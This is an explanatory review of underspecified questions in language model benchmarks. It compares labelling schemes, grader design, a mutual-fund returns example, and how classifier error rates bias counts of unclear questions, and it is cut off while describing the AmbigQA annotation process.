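# Underspecified questions in language model benchmarks: how common they are and what they do to scores

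## What makes a benchmark question underspecified

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of queries with a rule for grading each response. Researchers use the total grades to rank models or to track progress from one version to the next. This practice assumes that a competent reader can tell from a query's wording what a good response would look like, but many queries do not meet this assumption. For example, "What is the best team in the league?" does not specify the league or what "best" means, so a reply that names one team may be right or irrelevant depending on facts missing from the query.

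A query is underspecified when its wording leaves open something that affects which response is good. The query's context is the set of facts about the user or the request that would settle the matter. In conversation, missing context is usually harmless because the other person already knows it or asks. A benchmark normally sends the query on its own and grades the first response. A low grade may then mean that the model lacked knowledge, or that it guessed a different meaning from the one the query's author intended. Underspecified queries are therefore one threat to construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability its users think it measures.

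### Items and graders

A benchmark item is a query together with the rule that grades a response to it. A query that causes no problems under one rule can lead a model to give an answer that another rule marks wrong.

Most factual benchmarks use an answer key, a list of the answers that count as correct. For "What is the capital of France?" the key holds "Paris". Models rarely reply in exactly the key's words, so benchmarks need a way to compare a response with the key. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) uses two methods. One is a word-overlap score (F1), which balances the share of the response's words that occur in the key against the share of the key's words that occur in the response. The other averages two verdicts from a language model that compares the response with the key. In both methods, whoever wrote the key has decided in advance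 what the right answer is.

Coding benchmarks often check what a model's code does by running hidden tests, which the model cannot see. Any code that passes counts as correct, however it is written, so hidden tests allow more variation than an answer key. But they can still depend on decisions that the task description leaves out. If the description is "add a function that returns the size of a file" and the tests require kilobytes, a function that returns bytes will fail even though it does what the description requires.

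Chat benchmarks seldom have reference answers. Instead, a rater sees the query and two responses, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The rater may be a person or an autorater, a language model that judges other models' responses. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its response. Because there is usually no reference answer to check verdicts against, researchers also measure the agreement rate, which is the average share of raters who chose the majority verdict on an item. With three raters, a unanimous verdict contributes 100% and a two-to-one split contributes about 67%.

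### Five labels, and how they overlap

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) defines five labels for queries in chat-like benchmarks. Most of the discussion of underspecification in benchmarks can be put in terms of these labels.

A query is incomplete when it lacks information needed to understand or fulfill the request, such as a question that asks for the best team in a league without naming the league. It is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct interpretations, as with "What is a transformer?", which could refer to an electrical device or a kind of neural network. It is subjective when the answer depends on a person's values or tastes, as with "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" An open-ended query, such as "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?", has many acceptable detailed answers, while a closed-ended query, such as one asking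 for the capital of France, needs a specific, short answer.

A question can have more than one of these labels. The question about the best team is incomplete because it doesn't name the league, and subjective because fans who know which league it is will still disagree. Malaviya and colleagues therefore let a query carry several labels, so the shares they report add up to well over 100%.

Naik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity in Interactions*, assume that no question is both incomplete and ambiguous. They define the terms by imagining an oracle that knows everything and is always correct. A question is incomplete if the oracle returns no answer, and ambiguous if it returns more than one. These definitions make the assumption hard to avoid, since an oracle cannot return no answer and several answers at once. But the assumption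 fits real queries badly. "Which transformer should I buy for it?" contains a word with several senses and a pronoun that refers to nothing, and a person trying to help would have to ask about both.

### When an item is defective

The labels describe queries, but an item's quality also depends on the grader. A little notation helps distinguish a query's label from the item's quality.

Write I(q) for the set of interpretations of a query q, where an interpretation is one admissible way of filling in what q leaves open. Each interpretation i has its own set of acceptable answers, A(i). Write G for the set of responses that the grader accepts. The item is defective when two conditions hold together:

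1. A(i) and A(j) differ for at least two interpretations i and j in I(q).
2. G includes the acceptable answers for some interpretations but not for others.

A gap in a question's wording does no harm if the acceptable answers are the same under every interpretation. If the answers differ, the item can still be sound if the grader accepts a good answer under any interpretation. Benchmark developers can therefore repair a defective item by rewording the question until only one interpretation remains, or by widening what the grader accepts.

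In preference grading, a rater ranks two responses instead of accepting or rejecting each. An item is then defective if response X is better under one interpretation and response Y under another, and the rater doesn't know which interpretation applies. Malaviya and colleagues give the example "Is coffee good for you?" A reply about antioxidants and mental alertness may suit most readers, but it would be unacceptable to a user with certain health conditions. A rater who knows nothing about the user's health has no good way to compare that reply with a more cautious one.

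An open-ended query can belong to a sound item. Hundreds of different summaries of recent mRNA research might be good, and if the raters would accept any accurate and recent one, having so many good answers is not a defect. Open-endedness is about the size of A(i), while the damage comes from differences between A(i) and A(j). The two can occur together. "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" is open-ended, and a good explanation for a schoolchild is also a poor one for a microbiologist. Such an item is sound only if the rater knows who the reader is, or if the two responses being compared would rank the same way for either reader.

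A question can look clear and still be defective. Huang and colleagues found an example in TriviaQA, a benchmark of quiz questions, that someone skimming for vague wording would probably miss. The question is about who composed "The Wedding March", and it gives "Here Comes The Bride" in brackets as another name for the piece, but these are two different works. Mendelssohn wrote the Wedding March for *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, while "Here Comes the Bride" is the bridal chorus from Wagner's *Lohengrin*. The answer key lists only Mendelssohn, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was marked wrong for answering Wagner.

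The account does not cover every bad item. Another of their examples, from HotpotQA, asks for the code name of a landing barge that supplied hot meals, and the answer key gives "Operation Neptune". That is the name of an operation, not a barge, and it is difficult to find any reading of the question that makes the answer correct. The problem seems to be an error in the key rather than an ambiguity in the wording, but the item was still labelled "underspecified".

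Whether a question is underspecified also depends on which interpretations count as admissible. Naik and colleagues describe a child whose height is the square root of another child's height of 4 feet. Arithmetic gives two answers, plus 2 and minus 2, but the oracle returns only plus 2, because heights are positive. Lists of interpretations can also contain errors. The language model that classified the "Wedding March" question for Huang and colleagues offered, as one candidate, a tune from a 1935 film of *The Wizard of Oz*; the famous film dates from 1939. Lenient criteria for admitting interpretations will therefore identify far more underspecified questions than strict criteria.

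### One question, five correct figures

Finance provides an unusually clear example because anyone with the records can compute the right answer under each interpretation. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) uses the query "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" Investors in this Indian mutual fund can choose a Direct plan, bought without a distributor, or a Regular plan, whose fees include the distributor's commission. They can let gains accumulate (the Growth option) or take payouts, and they can invest a lump sum or a fixed amount every month. The study computes five defensible answers from public price records up to 30 September 2026.

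| Holding | Measure | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Direct plan, Growth, monthly investment | Five years, allowing for the date of each payment | 13.66% |
| Regular plan, Growth | Three years | 13.97% |
| Direct plan, Growth | Three years | 14.72% |
| Regular plan, with payouts | Three years, allowing for the date of each payment | 15.12% |
| Direct plan, Growth, lump sum | Five years | 15.67% |

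All five figures are correct because the user specified neither the plan nor the period. The choice matters, since on an investment of one million rupees over three years, the gap between the Direct and Regular plans is about 29,300 rupees. If the answer key held only one of the figures, the item would be defective in the sense above.

The count of five excludes misreadings. For example, treating the price of a payout unit as the price of a Growth unit gives 3.62%. A grader should reject that answer, which Yadav and colleagues call a misreading because it leaves out the money the investor has already received.

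The study treats an open detail as material only when changing it moves the answer beyond the reporting tolerance, and only material details count in the scoring. For returns of this kind, the tolerance is 5% of the reference figure, with a minimum of half a percentage point. Without this rule, almost any question would count as underspecified, because almost any question leaves some detail open. For one of the ten funds in the study, the choice between a lump sum and monthly investment was immaterial, so ignoring that choice did not count as a failure.

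A grader's tolerance can also let through a figure that answers a different question. Suppose the key is 14.72%. The tolerance is then 0.74 points, and the grader accepts anything from 13.98% to 15.46%. The Regular plan's 13.97% falls just outside that range, while the payout investor's 15.12% falls inside, although it answers a different question about a different plan. A model that computed all five figures correctly and stated one at random would pass two times in five, and one of those two passes would be accidental. If the key were 15.12%, both 14.72% and 15.67% would pass, though neither would pass if the other were the key. Yadav and colleagues encountered the narrow margin and decided to score the plan by the label the model attached to its figure instead of by the figure.

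They also hold that a number alone is not a good answer here, even if it matches the key. If the assistant knows which plan the investor holds, it should answer for that plan. Otherwise it should state the basis for its figure and name the material alternatives, asking the user only when it has nothing to go on. Most benchmarks are less strict. By this standard, accepting all five numbers would not fully fix the question, because a model could still get full marks by picking one reading without stating it. People disagree about whether that should count as success because they disagree about what the benchmark is for. It can be acceptable in a test of arithmetic, but probably not in a test of whether people can rely on the assistant.

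### Competing schemes

Malaviya and colleagues focused on chat queries, where raters compare responses. Huang and colleagues worked on short factual questions with answer keys and used a narrower definition. They count a question as underspecified if its interpretation cannot be uniquely determined without additional context, and they divide such questions into four types according to where in the wording information is missing.

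Some questions omit a component that normally goes with one of their expressions. For example, "Ok Google, what's the capital?" doesn't name a country. Others contain an ambiguous word or reference, such as a question about when "the Giants" last reached the playoffs, since a football team and a baseball team share that name. A third group has a clear general meaning but leaves the perspective or level of detail open. For example, the First World War "broke out" at one moment in the political sense and at another in the military sense. The last group leaves a standard or preference open, such as a request for the "best" smartwatches.

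Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, use another division, with eight categories under three headings. Two categories cover words and sentences with several meanings. Four cover missing details about people, times, places or anything else. The last two depend on the model's knowledge. One is for queries that mention something the model has no information about, such as a question about the price of a "Samsung Chromecast", and the other is for queries that contradict themselves. Zhang, Qin and colleagues call all eight "ambiguous", so their use of the word is roughly as broad as "underspecified" is elsewhere, and much broader than Malaviya and colleagues' use of "ambiguous".

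Going by the definitions, the three schemes line up roughly like this.

| What is open | Malaviya and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary detail | Incomplete | Missing component | Missing time, place or other detail |
| Which thing a word or name refers to | Ambiguous | Undetermined word or reference | Lexical ambiguity |
| The sense or level of detail | No separate label | Undetermined perspective or granularity | No separate category |
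| The standard or taste | Subjective | Undetermined standard or preference | Missing personal detail |
| Which of many good responses to give | Open-ended | No type | No category |
| Whether the query makes sense to the model | No label | No type | Unfamiliar; contradiction |

The categories correspond only loosely across papers, so readers who agree on what is wrong with a question could still classify it differently. Zhang and colleagues give "When did he land on the moon?" as an example of semantic ambiguity. Malaviya and colleagues use a pronoun with nothing to refer to as their standard example of an incomplete query. Under Huang and colleagues' categories, the same question would be an undetermined reference.

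The largest difference is in the row for open-ended queries. Malaviya and colleagues place open-endedness on a scale of underspecification, while Huang and colleagues have no type for it and would presumably treat a plain request to explain antibiotics as fully specified. So two teams could examine the same benchmark and report very different shares of underspecified questions without either making a mistake.

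For the four types, people who write graders can list a question's possible interpretations, such as each country it might mean, each bearer of a shared name or each sense of "broke out". The list may be long, but an answer key can in principle include an answer for each. This isn't possible when the standard is undetermined. Huang and colleagues note that such a question may have infinitely many interpretations, since "best" depends on each user's budget and habits. No key could cover them all, so the grader needs either the user's standard or a different kind of judgement.

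### Where the idea comes from

*Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) traces the distinction between underspecification and ambiguity to a 1975 paper by the linguists Arnold Zwicky and Jerrold Sadock. An ambiguous sentence has several readings, while an underspecified sentence may have only one, with details the listener fills in from the situation. For example, "Don't spend too much" has a single reading, but the speaker hasn't said whether they mean money or time. Every ambiguous sentence is underspecified, since picking out the right reading takes outside information, but not every underspecified sentence is ambiguous, so "underspecified" is the wider term.

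The linguist Markus Egg later sorted underspecified expressions by whether their readings share the same grammatical structure and the same word meanings. "Andrei approached Danny; Yevgeni, too" keeps the same structure and word meanings whether Yevgeni approached Danny or Andrei approached Yevgeni. In "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope", the word meanings stay the same, but the structure depends on whether "with a telescope" describes the looking or the bag. "Don't spend too much" has one structure, but its meaning is open. The last class contains words such as "plant", whose senses differ in both respects. Huang and colleagues drew on this literature for their own types, but they treat differences of perspective as a separate phenomenon, while some linguists treat them as a form of lexical ambiguity.

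Linguists mostly regard underspecification as convenient, because it lets people be brief and rely on shared knowledge for the rest. It became a measurement problem in information retrieval, the study of search engines. In *Ambiguous requests*, Spärck-Jones, Robertson and Sanderson (2007) observed that researchers had tested retrieval systems on the assumption that each request stood for a single information need, and that experience with search engines showed this to be far from true.

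Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, give the example of the query "UPS", which could mean the parcel company, an uninterruptible power supply, or the University of Puget Sound. Assessors usually judged pages against a written description of the user's need that the search system did not receive, so a page about any of the three could be judged relevant or irrelevant depending on that description. The organisers of the main tests excluded such obviously ambiguous queries, which real search engines cannot do. Less obvious cases are harder to exclude. Kolla (2012), in *Novelty and Diversity in Retrieval Evaluation*, gives the example of "tennis lessons", where the user may want a class nearby, lessons for a child, videos, or advice on starting a business.

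By 2009, search researchers had a working remedy for underspecified queries. TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, gave participants 50 short queries and withheld a list of three to eight distinct needs behind each. Assessors judged every page separately for each need. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*, by Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff, describes two types of query. For an ambiguous query such as "the current", someone looking for the Minnesota radio programme has no use for the New Jersey newspaper of the same name. For a "faceted" query such as "volvo", someone looking for car reviews may also find a dealer's address useful.

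One of the track's two measures then averaged the results across needs. Five pages that all served the radio listeners would score 1 for that need, 0 for the three others on the list, and 0.25 overall. The other measure rewarded variety by halving the credit each time a page repeated something a higher-ranked page had supplied. In a companion task, assessors judged pages against a single description, but could mark a page "not relevant, but reasonable" if it might suit another sensible interpretation of the query.

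Yadav and colleagues similarly recommend that a language model benchmark include a computed reference answer for every admissible reading of a question. They could compute these answers because fund plans and tax rules have formal definitions. The TREC organisers had no such definitions, so they drew their lists of needs from a commercial search engine's logs and aimed to make them representative rather than exhaustive.

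## Counts made by language models that label queries

The simplest way to count underspecified queries is to ask a language model to label each one. These labels cost little, so researchers can cover thousands of queries. But the percentages depend on the definition the model uses and how often it mislabels queries. Malaviya and colleagues have published such a count for chat queries, and Huang and colleagues for factual questions with answer keys.

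### Labels for 3,580 chat queries

Malaviya and colleagues sampled queries at random from five benchmarks. Most (2,500) came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type their own prompts and compare two models' replies. The rest came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions (645); ExpertQA, questions from experts in various fields (300); KIWI, instructions for writing answers to research questions (78); and MT-Bench, a small set of conversational tasks (57).

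The paper's five labels come from iterative qualitative coding, a method of reading examples, drafting categories and revising them as more examples come in. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, then labelled the whole sample. The paper gives percentages, and the number of queries can be calculated from them.

| Label | Queries | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 2,727 | 76.17% |
| Closed-ended | 983 | 27.46% |
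| Subjective | 669 | 18.69% |
| Incomplete | 654 | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous | 67 | 1.87% |

The shares add up to 142%, an average of 1.4 labels per query, so adding up rows doesn't give the share of queries with a problem, but the rows do set limits on it. Between 18.7% and 38.8% of the sample is incomplete, ambiguous or subjective. The share is 18.7% if all the incomplete and ambiguous queries are also subjective, and 38.8% if no query has two of these labels. If open-ended queries count as well, the share is at least 76%. The same labels could therefore be used to report that about a fifth, two fifths or three quarters of queries are underspecified, and the largest figure requires counting a request for an explanation of antibiotics as underspecified.

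The prompt that Malaviya and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o briefly defines each label and gives one worked example, "best team in the league", which it labels incomplete, subjective and closed-ended. A closed-ended query can therefore be unclear, and some of the 983 are probably underspecified in the same way as the example, so the table does not show that 27% of the sample is well specified.

The counts in the two rows add up to 130 more than the sample size, so the model must have labeled at least 130 queries as both open-ended and closed-ended. Yet the prompt defines a closed-ended query as one that requires a single concise answer and an open-ended query as one that has no such answer. Some of the 130 may be two-part messages, such as a request for a date followed by a request for an explanation. Others may be labeling mistakes.

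The 1.87% for ambiguity looks surprisingly low, perhaps partly because the prompt reserves the label for queries whose different readings "cause confusion about what is being asked". A query with one obvious reading and one less obvious reading may not confuse anyone, so GPT-4o could reasonably leave it unlabelled. The prompt also separates incomplete queries from ambiguous ones. Another possibility is that GPT-4o misses some ambiguous queries by defaulting to the most common meaning of a word. People who searched for alternative answers to a sample of Natural Questions found more than one answer for over half of the questions. Those were different queries and the standard was more lenient, but the gap is wide enough that 1.87% is a poor estimate of how many queries have more than one reading.

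Small percentages are also the most sensitive to labelling errors. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled 2% of clear queries as ambiguous, it would produce the reported figure even with no ambiguous queries in the sample. If it never made that mistake but identified only one in ten ambiguous queries, the true share would be nearly 19%. The paper does not compare the type labels with human labels, so readers cannot tell which of these is closer to the truth.

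The paper also does not break the rates down by benchmark. Chatbot Arena supplied 70% of the sample, so the pooled figures mostly describe what visitors to that site type. Readers can infer almost nothing about MT-Bench from them, because the pooled rate would be only 1.6 percentage points higher if all 57 of its queries were incomplete than if none were. Finding out how often MT-Bench or KIWI queries are incomplete would require labeling them separately, and 57 or 78 queries would still give only a rough estimate.

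### Queries that could use context

In a separate test on the same 3,580 queries, Malaviya and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro whether knowing the context of each query would help. When a model answered yes, it also wrote up to ten follow-up questions with plausible answers. All three models answered yes for 1,881 queries, or 53% of the sample. The team used those queries in experiments on how context changes raters' verdicts.

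Queries can easily meet this test, because the prompt's definition of context includes the user's age and profession, the preferred length and format of the reply, and whether the user wants citations. The prompt excludes objective questions with straightforward answers, but one of its worked examples marks "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" as needing context, such as the reader's background in biology. So the models were judging whether a reply could be better tailored to its reader, which is true of a great many requests that anyone would understand.

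The two sets of labels differ for many queries. The models all judged that 1,881 queries needed context, but GPT-4o labeled at most 1,390 queries incomplete, ambiguous or subjective, so at least 491 of the 1,881 had none of those labels. GPT-4o also labeled 2,727 queries open-ended, and for at least 846 of these, at least one model judged that no context was needed.

Requiring three models to agree guards against the quirks of any one model, but not against biases they share. Some evidence on this comes from the follow-up questions, which Malaviya and colleagues kept only if all three models rated them important. They then recruited 251 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and had three of them check the questions for each of 154 queries. The people judged about 76% of the questions important, so they disagreed with the unanimous models about a quarter of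 the time. The check covered only queries that the models had selected, so it cannot show how many queries the models wrongly left out.

Herlihy and colleagues (2024) used a stricter threshold and got a lower number. They classified a random sample from OpenAssistant, a collection of prompts that people wrote for chatbots, and found 23% of it "severely underspecified", according to *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), a master's thesis that led to the 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues. This is close to the 18% of queries that GPT-4o labelled incomplete, though the two studies used different prompts and definitions.

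### A classifier for factual questions

Huang and colleagues used an ordinary language model with a short prompt to classify each question as either fully specified or underspecified. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert analyst and write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It doesn't define "underspecified" or include labelled examples, so the verdicts depend on how the model interprets the word.

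To choose a model, they assembled 855 test questions that other researchers had already labelled. The questions come from CLAMBER, described in the previous section; IN3, a set of requests that its creators labelled vague or clear; and CoCoNot, whose underspecified questions mostly leave out a place or a time. Of the 855, 424 count as underspecified and 431 as fully specified, so random guessing would get about half of them right.

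Ten models scored between 51% and 71%. Huang and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, which reached 71%. It also had the best result, 77%, on a separate set of 150 questions that one of the authors, a specialist in formal linguistics, had checked by hand. Cleaner labels may explain part of the improvement. But the 150 also include questions from a fourth collection, AmbigNQ, and these may be easier because the researchers took only uncontroversial examples from it.

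Huang and colleagues then applied the classifier to four benchmarks, using all 824 questions in FRAMES and 1,000 from each of the others. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. HotpotQA contains questions that crowdworkers wrote to require information from more than one article. TriviaQA contains questions written by trivia enthusiasts. Many FRAMES questions chain several facts together. The classifier flagged 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions, with Natural Questions and HotpotQA in between.

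Huang's thesis reports rates of underspecified questions obtained with an earlier prompt for three of the benchmarks: 30.0% for Natural Questions, 39.4% for HotpotQA and 9.8% for TriviaQA. That prompt names the four types of underspecification and includes 150 worked examples. It scored 73% on the 855 test questions, against 71% for the plain prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Although the two prompts scored about the same, the plain prompt gave a rate of 15.9% for TriviaQA, more than one and a half times the earlier prompt's 9.8%. Each rate came from 1,000 questions, and the gap between them is about twice the usual 95% margin for sampling error.

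The classifier saw only the questions. The people who wrote HotpotQA's questions had particular articles in front of them, and the benchmark can also supply those articles to the model being tested. A question about "the landing barge" may be clear to someone reading an article about one barge. The 39.4% rate therefore applies to HotpotQA when it is used without its articles, which is common.

The abstract that Huang and colleagues published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026 gives a range from 16% to "over 60%", while the version of the paper with the FRAMES figure of 53.4% gives 16% to "over 50%". A change of classifier seems unlikely, since it would probably have moved the 16% figure for TriviaQA too. A fifth benchmark is a more likely explanation. The version with the lower range lists *GaRAGe* in its introduction beside the other four benchmarks,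 but has no results for it. *GaRAGe*, by Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, introduced 2,366 questions for testing models that answer from retrieved documents. Huang and colleagues may have tested it and then removed it, although neither abstract explains the change. The 53.4% is the safer figure to cite because it comes with a named benchmark and a known number of questions.

### Equal accuracy, different counts

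The error in a classifier's count depends on which mistakes it makes, as well as on its accuracy. If it wrongly flags as many clear questions as it misses underspecified ones, the count will be correct even if many of its labels are wrong. If it makes one of these mistakes more often than the other, the count will be too high or too low.

Huang's thesis reports separate F1 scores for underspecified and fully specified questions for several models, which is enough to work out whether each model overcounts or undercounts underspecified questions. Each score equals 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of questions the model correctly put in that class and E is its total number of errors. Qwen3-4B scored 0.72 on the underspecified questions and 0.69 on the fully specified ones. Since its correct labels and errors add up to 855, it made about 252 errors and correctly labelled about 323 of the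 424 underspecified questions and about 280 of the 431 fully specified ones.

The first of these proportions, 323 out of 424 or 0.76, is the classifier's sensitivity, the share of underspecified questions it flags. The second, 280 out of 431 or 0.65, is its specificity, the share of fully specified questions it does not flag. The same calculation works for three other models that also had an accuracy of 0.71.

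| Model | Underspecified questions flagged | Fully specified questions flagged | All questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 35% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 27% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 18% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 10% | 30% |

Just under 50% of the questions in the test set are actually underspecified. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B were equally accurate on these questions, but a team using Llama-3.3-70B would have reported 30%, and a team using Qwen3-4B would have reported 55%. With Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker model, the figure would have been about 97%, because it labeled nearly every question underspecified. Huang and colleagues sensibly chose Qwen3-4B because it was small and did best across their two test sets. But if the models have the same biases on real benchmarks, that choice also made the reported rates higher than most of the alternatives would have.

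### Correcting for errors

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they have a standard correction. Let p be the true share of underspecified questions. The classifier flags a share equal to sensitivity × p, plus (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) for the clear questions it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

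Suppose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.77, the accuracy on the hand-checked questions. For FRAMES, the true share would be (0.534 − 0.23) / 0.54, or about 56%, close to the observed 53.4%. For TriviaQA, it would be (0.159 − 0.23) / 0.54, or about −13%. A negative share is impossible, so at least one of the assumed error rates must be wrong for TriviaQA.

The error rates from the 855 questions make the problem worse. For the 2026 prompt, the table below uses a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.65. For the thesis prompt, Huang's F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.73 imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.71.

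| Benchmark and prompt | Observed share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| FRAMES, 2026 prompt | 53.4% | 45% |
| TriviaQA, 2026 prompt | 15.9% | −47% |
| HotpotQA, thesis prompt | 39.4% | 22% |
| Natural Questions, thesis prompt | 30.0% | 2% |
| TriviaQA, thesis prompt | 9.8% | −41% |

These corrected figures are not better estimates than the observed ones. The TriviaQA figures are impossible, and the Natural Questions figure is so sensitive to the inputs that raising the specificity from 0.71 to 0.75 would lift it from 2% to 10%. The table does show that the classifier behaves differently on the benchmarks than on the test questions.

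A classifier that flags underspecified questions more often than clear ones cannot flag a larger share of the clear questions than of the whole set. The classifier flagged 15.9% of TriviaQA, so it wrongly flagged at most 15.9% of the clear questions there. Its specificity on TriviaQA was therefore at least 0.84, compared with 0.65 on the test questions. This difference makes sense because the clear questions chosen for the test collections often resemble unclear ones, while a quiz question usually has enough detail to point to a single answer.

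The formula can still give a range when specificity is unknown. If the classifier catches 76% of underspecified questions on every benchmark, the true share for TriviaQA could be anywhere from zero to 21%. The upper figure assumes that the classifier never flagged a clear question by mistake. For FRAMES, the same assumption gives an upper figure of 70%, while the test-set specificity of 0.65 gives 45%. The true share would be below 45% if the classifier wrongly flags a larger proportion of clear questions in FRAMES than it did in the test set. FRAMES probably has more underspecified questions than TriviaQA, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

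Accuracy also varied between collections. Qwen3-4B was right on 81% of the CoCoNot questions, 73% of the IN3 questions and 65% of the CLAMBER questions. CoCoNot mostly tests for a missing place or time, while CLAMBER covers a wide range of problems. Accuracy varied this much among collections built to study unclear questions, so there is little reason to expect it to stay constant on benchmarks built for other purposes.

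Natural Questions is the most worrying case. The thesis originally had a fourth group of 300 test questions from AmbigNQ, which took them from Natural Questions. Every model Huang tried scored at about chance on this group, with accuracies from 43% to 61%. Huang left the group out of the main results, and the 2026 paper left it out of the set of 855. Including it would have lowered Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy from 71% to between 64% and 68%.

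One reason for the decision was that AmbigNQ's annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, which finds differences that few readers would think of. Huang also suspected that they applied the standard inconsistently. But AmbigNQ was the only test material that came from one of the four benchmarks. A classifier at chance level flags ambiguous and unambiguous questions equally often, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1 and the correction formula divides by a number close to zero. If AmbigNQ's standard is right, the 30.0% for Natural Questions therefore carries no information about how many of its questions are ambiguous. If the standard is too lenient, as Huang argues, there is still no test of how well the classifier works on an ordinary sample from that benchmark.

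### What the classifiers get wrong

Huang reviewed the questions on which the models disagreed with the labels. Some of the models' mistakes were oversights. Asked to judge "When do we celebrate veterans day this year?", Qwen3-4B assumed that "we" meant Americans and called the question fully specified. Other mistakes came from gaps in knowledge. With the thesis prompt, the same model flagged a request for a joke about a bird native to Antarctica as underspecified, saying that Antarctica has no native birds.

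Many of the disagreements are about how much detail a question needs. A version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged a request for the population of Australia in 2021 because the user had not named a source or a day of the year. Few people would call that question unclear, and the difference between sources is small. It would count as clear under a rule like the one Yadav and colleagues used for investment returns, which ignores details too small to matter. But DeepSeek-V3 did not flag a request for a gluten-free brownie recipe. Human labellers had called that request vague, although most cooks would probably be happy with any good recipe.

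Some of the labels are hard to defend. The test set labels a request for the ten best rock guitarists of all time as fully specified, but a request for the ten best-rated restaurants in New York City as underspecified. Huang suggests that the labellers may have had a widely accepted ranking of guitarists in mind. But restaurants have published ratings, so the opposite labels are at least as easy to defend. One model labelled the guitarist request underspecified and another labelled the restaurant request fully specified, and both answers counted as errors.

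This may explain why larger models did no better. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and the largest DeepSeek models in the thesis, which have 671 billion, all scored about 71%. If the main difficulty were understanding the questions, the larger models should have had an advantage. The similar scores fit better with a test set whose collections follow different standards, because a model that applies a single standard cannot score well on all of them. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would presumably make fewer mistakes about birds, but they would still have to guess which standard a labeller had applied to the word "best".

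Sometimes the model's verdict didn't match its reasoning. For a question about when the World Cup was last held in the United States, Qwen3-4B's reasoning was that several sports have a World Cup, but the user most likely meant football, so the question was clear enough. The model then labelled the question underspecified, which counted as correct because it agreed with the test set. Huang found 14 such mismatches among the 855 questions by asking the model to rate how strongly each piece of reasoning supported a verdict of "fully specified". In nine of them, the rating agreed with the test set and the original verdict did not. A yes-or-no label doesn't show that the reasoning in cases like these included points on both sides.

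### Unclear or just difficult

A classifier can also label a question unclear when it is only difficult. FRAMES includes a question about who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. The composer is Franz Liszt, and the answer key gives Almroth Wright, who developed a typhoid vaccine. Qwen3-4B flagged the question on the grounds that the father's cause of death is uncertain. That uncertainty is about a historical fact, and the question's wording has only one sensible interpretation.

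If the classifier often makes this mistake, it would do so especially often on FRAMES, because each additional fact in a chain is another source of uncertainty for a small model. Part of the 53.4% would then reflect how hard the benchmark is for Qwen3-4B. Huang and colleagues do not report how many questions were flagged because of this mistake.

The same confusion affects what the labels can show about scores. Huang had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the questions and compared their word-overlap scores (0 to 100) between the two groups.

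| Benchmark | GPT-4o, clear | GPT-4o, flagged | Gemini, clear | Gemini, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48.2 | 31.4 | 47.3 | 36.0 |
| HotpotQA | 52.5 | 35.7 | 60.2 | 42.0 |
| TriviaQA | 87.0 | 78.4 | 88.2 | 82.2 |

Both models did worse on the flagged questions in every benchmark, though Gemini's gap on TriviaQA was small enough to be chance. With the 2026 prompt, Huang and colleagues found significant gaps for both models on all four benchmarks. Unclear wording would produce these gaps, but so would a classifier that flags obscure or complicated questions, because models get more of those wrong even when they are clearly worded.

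The comparison can't separate these explanations, so Huang and colleagues rewrote the flagged questions and tested the models again. The rewritten questions also provide a rough check on the classifier, which judged 64% to 86% of them fully specified, depending on the benchmark and the model that did the rewriting. Each of the rest is either a question that the rewriting failed to fix or a clear question that the classifier flagged anyway, and a person would have to read them to tell which.

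## Counts made by people who search for other answers

Some ambiguities show up only when someone tries to answer the question. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, therefore paid people to look for answers to 14,042 Google queries. This was the first large count made this way. The queries came from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions limited to questions with short answers. The resulting dataset, AmbigNQ, is the one on which the models in Huang's thesis scored at about chance.

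### How the workers searched

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, received a question and a search box limited to English Wikipedia. They listed every plausible answer they could find. If they found more than one, they rewrote the question for each answer, changing as few words as possible, so that the new version had only that answer.

The Wikipedia article on the film gives two dates that could answer the question "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?" The premiere took place on 4 November 2001 at a London cinema, the Odeon Leicester Square, and the general release in Britain and America followed on 16 November. To specify which date is meant, one rewrite of the question adds "at the Odeon Leicester Square" and the other adds "in cinemas".

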